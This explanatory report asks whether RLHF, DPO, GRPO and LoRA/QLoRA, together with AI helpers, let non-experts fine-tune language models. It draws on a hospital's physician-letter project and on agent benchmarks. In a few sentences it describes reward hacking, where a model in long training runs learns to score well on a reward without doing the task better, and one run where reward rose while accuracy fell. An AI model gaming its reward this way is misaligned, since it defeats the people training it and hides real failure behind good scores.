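# Do RLHF and similar techniques let non-experts fine-tune language models with AI doing the work?

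## What the question asks

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A hospital might use it to get letters that read like its own doctors' letters. This used to require a machine-learning engineer, but two developments may have changed that. Training methods have become simpler, and language models have become good enough at programming to advise on the training or even carry it out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, is one possible explanation for the second development. The question is whether these advances now let a non-expert, meaning someone who can say what a model should do but has no training in machine learning, fine-tune a model by having an AI do the work.

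### From predicting text to following instructions

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The base version may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because the question looks like a line from an exam paper. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the same behaviour in a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

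All training after that first stage is post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects inputs paired with desired outputs and trains the model to reproduce the outputs word by word. Training on instructions with good answers is enough to turn a base model into one that responds to instructions. But someone has to write or curate the examples, the model learns the writers' mistakes along with their skill, and the method has no direct way to mark an output as bad. Yang's *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course on language processing, adds that SFT penalises all wrong words equally. If the example describes *Avatar* as a fantasy TV show, "adventure" and "musical" count as equal errors in place of "fantasy", although "adventure" is nearly right.

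RLHF works from judgements instead of model answers, and it usually comes after SFT. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score r. In the standard formulation, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

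so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developer then trains the language model towards outputs with high scores. Since the reward model is only a proxy for what people like, hard training against it tends to produce text that scores well and reads badly. A penalty for drifting from the starting point holds this in check. The full quantity to maximise, for an output s, is r(s) − β log(p′(s) / p(s)), where p′(s) is the probability of s under the model in training, p(s) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of drift.

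Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can train on the result of that check, called a verifiable reward, instead of using human judges. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, writes that SFT is for form, preference training for taste, and verifiable rewards for judgement. An instruct model is one that its developer has post-trained to follow instructions, and most models that people use today are instruct models.

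### Prompting or training

A clinic that wants help with its letters may not need to train a model. It can write a prompt, which describes the job and perhaps gives a few examples, and send that to an existing model each time. People have contrasted prompting with fine-tuning since the early days of GPT-3. Fine-tuning is harder than writing a prompt, which anyone can do, but it applies an optimiser to the task. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, step by step until the output comes closer to the target.

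Prompting a base model took some specialist skill. After post-training, a plain instruction usually works, so one effect of RLHF may be to let non-experts avoid fine-tuning altogether, rather than to make it easier. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch academic hospital where GPT-4 drafted answers to patients in 2024. The software sorted messages into four categories, each with its own prompt, and added details from the patient's chart to the prompt. The hospital didn't need to fine-tune the model to produce the drafts.

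OpenAI is closing an easy route to fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned one of its models lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice, so it is weak evidence that prompting has replaced fine-tuning. Newcomers must now use open models or another company's service.

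### One job and its decisions

Suppose the clinic does decide to train a model. The radiation oncology department of University Hospital Erlangen, in Germany, did so, and *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model for automated privacy-preserving physician letter* (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025) describes the job in enough detail to follow. The job involves seven decisions: which model to start from, what data to use, which training method to use, what settings to choose, how to run the training and fix it when it goes wrong, how to test the result, and whether the result is good enough.

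The team chose LLaMA, a family of models that Meta releases for download, so that patient data could stay inside the hospital. LLaMA-3 came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights), each available as a base or instruct model. The hospital's hardware ruled out the larger size, and the team took the base version because writing a letter is not a conversation. They also tried an older LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, but the smaller, newer model beat it on a trial task, so a newcomer choosing by size would have picked the worse of the two.

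The team had 14,479 letters as data. Each had to be split into an input, the table at its head (diagnoses, history, planned treatment, recipient and so on), and an output, the text from salutation to signatures. This pairing limits what the model can get right. The letters record what patients said in the consultation, which the tables often omit, so training on these pairs rewards the model for supplying decisions that aren't in its input. The team found that in letters under one physician's name, the words "recommended treatment" in the table always led to text in which the patient wanted time to think, while "planned treatment" led to text in which the patient had agreed.

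The method was QLoRA, a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The settings included the size of the added matrices (a rank of 32), the number of training steps (15,000) and the learning rate (0.00001), which governs how far each step moves the weights. The team used a smaller job, summarising 560 cases, to find good values. Bad settings can make a sound method fail. Lambert recalls that direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RLHF published in May 2023, produced no clearly influential model for months, until a few teams found that a lower learning rate worked.

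The final run took about 58 hours. Hou and colleagues report no failed runs, but papers seldom report them. Verma reports many, mostly from reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors, which is harder than Erlangen's SFT. In one, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. SFT can fail in a similar way, and the book devotes a chapter to a bug in masking, the step that marks which parts of each example the model should learn to produce. Such faults are hard for a novice because nothing crashes. A number rises as it should but for the wrong reason, so there is no error message to paste into a chat window.

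The team first used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. On the trial summaries, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2's score for single words from 0.161 to 0.352, where 1 is a perfect match. But ROUGE doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a wrong diagnosis, so five physicians also rated ten of the finished letters on a scale from 1 to 4. The averages were 2.9 for correctness and 3.4 for benefit in practice. Ten letters is a very small sample; one of Verma's rankings, based on 36 test samples, changed when the test grew to 500. The untuned LLaMA-2 was also a base model, so its low score is weak evidence of how a well-prompted instruct model would have done. Hou and colleagues cite a team whose LLaMA-3 8B scored high on two sections of a discharge letter with a careful prompt and no fine-tuning.

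Finally, someone has to decide whether to use the result. The lowest-rated letter stated that a woman with rectal cancer had agreed to brachytherapy (radiation from a source inside the body) and had appointments booked, when she had actually declined it. It also reported a gynaecological examination that never took place. The team concluded that a physician must check every letter, which they thought would usually take a minute or less. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* is less encouraging about a related task, drafting replies to patients with AI. It covers 35 studies and reports that the drafts were rated well, but that in live pilots adoption was low and nearly every draft needed editing.

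Non-experts did not do the Erlangen work. One author belongs to a pattern recognition laboratory, and the paper notes that some institutions lack the staff or technical expertise to do the same. The seven decisions call for different kinds of knowledge. A physician is the right person to judge a letter and has a good idea of what belongs in the data, but has no basis for choosing a learning rate. A hosted service can handle many of the technical decisions. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes training an OpenAI model on about 60,000 medical letters for roughly €500. OpenAI's tools set the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) automatically. The project team still had to prepare the data and judge the output. It also had no control over how long the model would remain available, and the model was out of service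 by the time the paper appeared.

### Three claims in one question

"RLHF and similar techniques let non-experts fine-tune" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

The question can mean whether newer methods make training simpler for anyone, even without an AI helper. Technical papers can test this by comparing how much memory different methods need on the same task, how many settings they have, and how often runs fail. A trial in which people of equal skill use the old and new methods would be better still. RLHF itself does not fit this reading well. Lambert calls it far more costly than simple instruction tuning and says that no book could give an exact recipe for a specific need, and Yang tells students that reinforcement learning on language models is still very hard to get right. If training has become simpler, that is probably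 due mostly to other developments, such as LoRA.

The question can also be whether RLHF produces helper models, AIs able to advise on the training or do it. Benchmarks and trials with novices can show whether the helpers are any good. Testing whether RLHF is the reason would require comparing helpers built from the same base model, with and without RLHF, on the same fine-tuning jobs. That comparison is rarely easy because developers combine RLHF with SFT, verifiable rewards and other methods. For example, Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI redid the post-training of its small OLMoE model, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, but that gain came from all the post-training methods combined.

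The question can also be whether RLHF makes the target model, the one the clinic wants to adapt, easier to tune. An instruct model already answers in roughly the right form, so it might need fewer examples. But further fine-tuning can accidentally undo the developer's earlier work, as CSET notes. The test is to fine-tune versions of the same model from before and after its RLHF stage on identical data and compare the results. Comparing base and instruct versions is easier to arrange but also includes the effect of SFT. The Erlangen team chose a base model and reported neither comparison.

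### Four degrees of autonomy

The second of these meanings, the one about helper models, also depends on how much of the work the AI does. There are four degrees to keep apart:

1. A person works from documentation, with no AI help.
2. A person takes advice from a chat assistant, which explains things and writes code. The person runs the code and reports back.
3. A person directs an agent, a helper model with tools that let it write code, run it and act on the results. The person sets the goal and can step in.
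4. An agent works alone, from the instruction to the finished model.

Published scales divide this differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Working from documentation falls below that scale. A chat assistant fits the operator level best, and a directed agent can fall anywhere from collaborator to approver. An agent working alone makes the user an observer, who has activity logs to read and an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers a scale based on the AI's role, where "consultant" means an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, rather than the human user.

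The agent working alone is the easiest case to measure, as in *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents post-train a base model on their own. Even if an agent can do the whole job, a novice with the same AI may do worse. A chat assistant has only what the person types in, and a novice may not know that there is a training log, or which line of it matters. An agent can read the log directly, so directing an agent mostly avoids that problem, but the person can still overrule it by rejecting a sound plan, stopping a slow run, or accepting a bad model because three sample letters read nicely. The organisers of a benchmark have also already picked the base model and the measure of success, whereas the clinic starts with "letters our doctors would sign", which someone has to turn into data and a test.

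When a program can score the result, directing an agent differs little from letting it work alone, because the novice can type one sentence and leave the rest to the agent. The difference shrinks further as agents improve. For the clinic's letters, the difficulty lies in writing that sentence and checking the result, since an agent can very competently pursue the wrong goal.

The inference also fails in reverse, because an agent that does poorly alone might do well under someone who is new to fine-tuning but knows the subject. A physician who had seen the patient would immediately spot the invented gynaecological examination, while an agent tuning for a higher ROUGE score might never catch it.

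## How training methods became simpler

### What classic RLHF requires

Later methods were designed to simplify the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three stages used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and only the first two needed human labels.

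The PPO stage looks for the model that maximises

average of r(s) − β KL(p′ ‖ p)

where r(s) is again the reward model's score for an output s, p′ is the model in training and p is the starting model. The average runs over outputs that the model in training writes itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p′(s)/p(s)) over those same outputs. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly used β = 0.05. At that price, an answer that training has made 20 times likelier loses 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 points. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from outputs close to the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable further away.

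SFT can calculate directly how each weight affects the error. A score for a finished answer offers no such route, because the model picks one word after another and picking isn't a smooth operation. PPO works by trial and error instead. One round goes like this:

1. The target model, which the technical literature calls the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
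3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, computes how likely it would have been to write the same answers. This gives the penalty.
4. A value model predicts what score to expect. The gap between the actual and the expected score is the advantage.
5. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. It limits how far one update can go, often to a change of about 20% in an answer's probability.
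6. PPO also corrects the value model towards the scores that the answers really got.

Each of the four models has a purpose. The reward model gives feedback in place of people because, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out, people can't give enough of it before every update. The value model is needed because a score of 6 is good on a prompt where answers usually get 4 but poor on one where they usually get 8.

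All this is expensive and hard to keep stable. The experiments in *Efficient RLHF* (2023) left out PPO on all the weights because of its "extreme cost". In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), the team couldn't load four full models, so they loaded one and built the other three as small additions to it, and their training was still unstable. OpenAI kept its reward model at 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. OpenAI also gave its contractors a screening test, detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

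### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal by a much shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective above and use the fact that its best possible solution has a known form. For a given prompt, it is

p*(s) = p(s) e^(r(s)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its original probability, adjusted up or down according to its score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can be turned round to give the score in terms of the model:

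r(s) = β log(p*(s)/p(s)) + β log Z

The formula for the probability that people prefer A to B uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). A and B answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. With the model in training in place of the ideal one, this leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = β log(p′(A)/p(A)) − β log(p′(B)/p(B))

DPO takes pairs in which people preferred A to B and trains the target model to minimize the loss, −log P(A over B). At the start p′ equals p, so d is 0, P(A over B) is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, d rises to 0.14, P(A over B) rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

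DPO doesn't need a reward model, a value model or new answers sampled during training. It resembles SFT with two answers per prompt instead of one, and a person can run it without understanding reinforcement learning. They still need the comparisons, a reference model, a value for β and a learning rate. Ideally, the comparisons should use the starting model's own answers. If they don't, Rafailov and colleagues advise an extra round of SFT on the preferred answers first.

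Rafailov and colleagues also claim that DPO needs no significant tuning of settings, which is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that the learning rate caused its slow start. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, and DPO did as well as PPO or better. Yang tells students that almost all open models now use DPO.

This kind of data appeals to a clinic because a physician can pick the better of two draft letters far faster than they can write an ideal one, and needs no knowledge of machine learning to do so.

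### Replacing the judge with a program

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, keeps reinforcement learning but drops the value model. This saves a lot of memory and computation, because the value model is typically as large as the target model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead has the target model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the expected score. The advantage of each answer is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

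A verifiable reward, such as one from a program that checks answers, also removes the need for a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a base model with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for the right format. A program checked final answers to mathematical problems and ran code against test cases. The training used no example answers or human comparisons. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because in long runs the model being trained tends to learn to score well without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

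GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of words long. The model also learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong, since every advantage is then zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by saving the useful samples until there are enough for an update. Whoever runs the training still needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

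Users also still have to choose settings, and a newcomer who copies a typical value can be far off. Yang gives 0.2 as a typical value for the clip range, which limits how far one update can go. DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1, 50 times higher, and warns that a lower value can degrade the model while a higher one may make training unstable.

The main limitation is that someone has to write a program that checks the answers. A program can tell whether a sum is right, but not whether a letter to a patient's GP is. When DeepSeek wanted R1 to handle general requests as well as reasoning, it went back to a reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. GRPO with verifiable rewards therefore simplifies training for mathematics and code, but the clinic's letters would still need most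 of the older apparatus.

### Training a small part of the model

DPO and GRPO shorten the procedure, but in their ordinary form they still update every weight. This takes a lot of memory, mostly because training has to store more than the weights themselves. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down into 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which way to move it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, not counting activations, the intermediate results that training must also hold. A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB.

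Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which makes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights to train, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

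The frozen weights need no gradients, higher-precision copies or running averages. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the file saved after training from 350 GB to 35 MB.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) goes further by compressing the frozen weights, storing each in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the method spaces them to fit the rough bell curve that trained weights follow, with about equally many weights assigned to each value. Each block of 64 weights also has its own scale. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them, and training changes only the adapter, the small matrices added to the model.

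The table applies the same accounting to each method for a target model of 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What training updates | What stays frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | target model, value model | reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
| DPO | target model | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | target model | reference model | 126 GB |
| SFT on all weights | target model | nothing | 112 GB |
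| SFT with LoRA | adapter | target model, 16-bit | 15 GB |
| SFT with QLoRA | adapter | target model, 4-bit | 6 GB |

These figures assume that the models in each row are the same size, that each weight being trained takes 16 bytes and each frozen weight 2, and that the adapter has 0.8% as many weights as the target model. The 4-bit row uses the 5,048 MB that Dettmers and colleagues report for a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, rather than the 3.5 GB that half a byte per weight would give. The figures leave out activations and the memory for generating answers, so actual training needs more. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists 30.9 GB for LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with four examples at a time, and 8.3 GB for the 4-bit version.

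Estimates of the memory needed for ordinary fine-tuning also depend on the accounting convention. Dettmers and colleagues put it at more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, which is 12 bytes per parameter rather than 16 and would mean 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of convention hardly matters beside the reduction QLoRA achieved. It brought the 65-billion-parameter model under 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card.

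Fine-tuning on one graphics card saves money and avoids the specialist engineering needed to split models across several cards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that PPO often requires such splitting for models above 7 billion parameters. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model for a biology problem with one ordinary card and public software.

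### When LoRA is as good as full fine-tuning

The most thorough comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using both methods, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and the resulting models were as good. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, and it also performed worse with large batches.

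In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training supplies. Grading an answer as right or wrong gives about one bit, so a run on 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

The match depends on where the adapters go. Hu and colleagues put them only on the attention matrices, the parts of the model that relate words to each other, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines found that this works clearly worse than putting adapters on the other large layers, even with about the same number of trained weights, so a newcomer who follows the original paper would choose the wrong layers. Dettmers and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that matching full fine-tuning required adapters on all layers, and that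 once all layers had adapters, the rank made no difference on their data.

The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times for very short runs. The rule is handy, although Thinking Machines has no good theory to explain it. Learning rates vary more in practice than the rule suggests. The Erlangen team used 0.00001, a twentieth of the 0.0002 that Dettmers and colleagues used for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The Erlangen team had tuned its value on a smaller job, so it may well have suited the letters, but someone looking for a number to copy would find both values.

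Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for every condition and compared the best runs, so its results show how well LoRA works with a good learning rate but give little indication of how well a first attempt would work. Thinking Machines and Baseten, a company that hosts models, both sell LoRA training and so have an interest in the answer. Baseten's test (2025) is the closest to the clinic's job. It trained models to write clinical notes and found that rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning on as many as 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at that size. By this measure, Erlangen's rank of 32 seems easily high enough for its 14,479 letters.

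Academic work is less settled. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave very different structures in the weight matrices, so equal scores on one task may not mean equal behaviour on others. Tastan et al., in *LoFT*, still see a performance gap and offer a LoRA variant that narrows it and has one fewer setting to choose. MBZUAI's article on that line of work, *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), acknowledges that fine-tuning an open model is still not easy. For a modest job like the clinic's, though, I expect the choice between the two methods to matter less than the data.

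### How much data, and who writes it

Dettmers and colleagues trained chatbots on several public datasets and found that 9,209 examples written by volunteers produced better chatbots than 450,000 examples selected from a much larger collection. Yang also teaches that instruction tuning doesn't take many examples, citing the 2023 paper *LIMA* ("less is more for alignment"). The 2025 experiments with LoRA mostly test how much data an adapter can absorb, so they don't show the minimum needed.

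The same work by Dettmers and colleagues shows why it would be hard to state a minimum number of examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, tripling the data from 50,000 to 150,000 examples raised the average score from 39.3 to 40.0, while changing the dataset moved it by up to about ten points. The large dataset that produced the worse chatbot produced the best exam score. Ten thousand suitable examples can train a better model than half a million unsuitable ones, but someone has to know which examples suit the model's purpose.

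Other models can now write the examples that OpenAI had to hire people to write for InstructGPT. Alpaca, a 2023 project at Stanford, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 outputs, most of them worked reasoning, and used them for SFT on smaller models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that SFT on R1's outputs brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% when large-scale reinforcement learning was applied to the model directly. When a stronger model can already do the task, training on its answers can be both the simplest method and the best one.

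AI can also do the comparisons. DeepSeek trained its reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. To label them, it had its V3 model judge each pair four times, with the order of the two answers shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The shuffling is necessary because AI judges can favour an answer based on its position, as Dettmers and colleagues saw in GPT-4.

None of this guarantees good data. The 7-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues trained on volunteers' conversations beat a larger Alpaca model by more than 20 percentage points on a chatbot test judged by GPT-4. An AI also can't reliably supply facts it wasn't given. It could turn Erlangen's tables into many fluent letters, but it would have to guess what the patients had decided.

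### Ready-made libraries and hosted training

Most people who fine-tune a model today use ready-made code for these methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains free libraries of such code. One of these, TRL, covers post-training, and its documentation includes the company's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, which gives simple instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines results. *OpenRLHF* (2024) presents a framework for the whole classic sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO, and describes it as easy to use.

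Libraries also include fixes that a newcomer wouldn't know to look for. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports much better results from PPO after rescaling the advantages within each batch. TRL already did this, so its users get the correction without having heard of the problem. They still have to put the data in the right format, pick a method and notice when a run has gone wrong. They can also run into ordinary software problems. For example, the TRL guide describes a version of the library that differs from the standard release, so users must install it from source code.

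With hosted training, users don't need their own hardware or have to install training software. Thinking Machines launched such a service, Tinker, around the time of its LoRA study. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, summarized the idea as making training easy because LoRA works well for most companies. However, Thinking Machines describes Tinker as a tool "for researchers and developers", and its users have to write code. OpenAI's service, which is now closing, left users with fewer technical choices to make.

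LoRA helps make such services affordable because a provider can keep one copy of a large model in memory and use it with many customers' adapters. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB with a shared model, compared with 35 TB as separate models.

### What these methods owe to RLHF

DPO and GRPO both build on RLHF. DPO keeps RLHF's objective and its human comparisons but removes the reinforcement learning. GRPO still uses reinforcement learning, but *DeepSeek-R1* says it was meant to simplify PPO and reduce the computing resources it needs. With a verifiable reward, GRPO also needs no human feedback.

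LoRA did not originate in RLHF. Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid storing a full copy of GPT-3 for every task, and they drew on earlier findings that large networks can learn a new task by changing in only a few directions. They tested LoRA on tasks such as classifying sentences and turning questions into database queries, and they describe it as independent of the training objective. They published it in June 2021, nine months before OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, though the dates are weak evidence because researchers had applied RLHF to language models by 2019. QLoRA later added compression, which also has nothing to do with human preferences. If anything, LoRA helped RLHF, since some of the teams above could not have run PPO without it.

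AI-written data depends on RLHF less directly. Base models are awkward to use for writing examples, and Alpaca's examples came from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. RLHF may have helped make that model useful, but so did SFT, and R1's reasoning examples came more from training with verifiable rewards.

The Erlangen team used supervised fine-tuning and QLoRA to train a base model on physicians' own letters. This training did not depend on RLHF.

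## Models compared before and after RLHF

RLHF may contribute little to the clinic's training run, but it could contribute a great deal to the AI that helps with it. A helper has to interpret a vague request and answer in a form a novice can use, and an agent has to keep doing this over dozens of steps. Comparing a model before and after post-training gives some idea of how much of that ability it already had.

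### InstructGPT and human preference

The best-known early comparison is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI's contractors judged outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, which suggests that RLHF partly made it easier to use abilities GPT-3 already had.

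Those figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with a supervised baseline, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This is good evidence for RLHF itself, at least as a way of producing answers that people like. People who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did, which suggests that the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of the contractors who supplied its training rankings.

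People can prefer an answer that isn't competent. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and none of OpenAI's ten prompt categories was for programming. RLHF also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and OpenAI had to mix some of the original training back in to limit the decline.

Early results suggested that InstructGPT's training would carry over to technical help. The model could answer questions about code even though its training data contained very few such requests, whereas GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. But InstructGPT sometimes failed to notice that a question rested on a false premise. This is a problem for novices, who may well ask how much to raise a learning rate that they should lower.

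### GPT-4 as an agent

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, published a more relevant comparison in March 2024. It gave 195 tasks to GPT-4's base model and two later releases, all using the same simple scaffold, which let them run system commands and Python code. The base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 release on 30% (±6). METR calculated the gain as 26 points from the unrounded rates, about as much as its most elaborate agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

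METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step the agent proposed eight actions and took the one the reward model scored highest. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Two popular scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

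The jump from 5% to 30% is large, but METR's methods may have exaggerated it. METR gave the base model a prompt that demonstrated how an agent behaves, but spent only a day or two getting the prompt to work. It also chose tasks that were suitably difficult for its current agents, which ran on post-trained models, and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once.

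The tasks also provide little evidence about fine-tuning. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the total weight, and most of the rest was programming and system administration. The only machine-learning task, fine-tuning an image-recognition model on photographs of food, had 1% of the weight.

The study also does not isolate the effect of RLHF. METR tested OpenAI's finished releases, so the gain reflects everything OpenAI did to GPT-4 after its initial training. METR's own reward model is not a test of RLHF either, because METR used it only to choose between actions and changed the tools at the same time.

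### Why agents gain more than exam-takers

Post-training usually makes much less difference on exam-style tests. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark of questions in Polish, compares nine base models with their instruct versions. The instruct versions scored from 1.8 points lower to 3.5 points higher. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the instruct version solved 91.5%.

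That last comparison favors base models because it counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. A novice usually takes the first answer and may not be able to tell which of 20 is correct. Small models also gained far more than large ones. On a harder set of problems, instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 29.0% to 67.2%. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of population statistics, found that instruct models did as well as or better than their base versions in every model family. On some tasks, the base version scored zero and the instruct version scored above zero.

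A plausible explanation is that a base model often has the knowledge but uses it unreliably, and unreliability hurts an agent more than a model taking an exam. If a model produces a usable command 90% of the time, its chance of producing 20 in a row is 12%. At 99%, the chance is 82%. This exaggerates the effect because real agents can recover from a bad command, but fine-tuning a model does take a long series of commands. METR's result therefore seems more relevant than exam scores to an AI that carries out the training.

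### How much of the gain is RLHF

Developers now do much more after initial training than OpenAI did with InstructGPT, notably using verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, says that RLHF and DPO make a model helpful and safe, while verifiable rewards teach it reasoning, mathematics and programming. It calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. If that is right, a helper that writes good training code today may have learned to do so more from programs that checked its code than from people who compared its answers. However, measured results don't separate the effects of the two methods as clearly as the textbook does.

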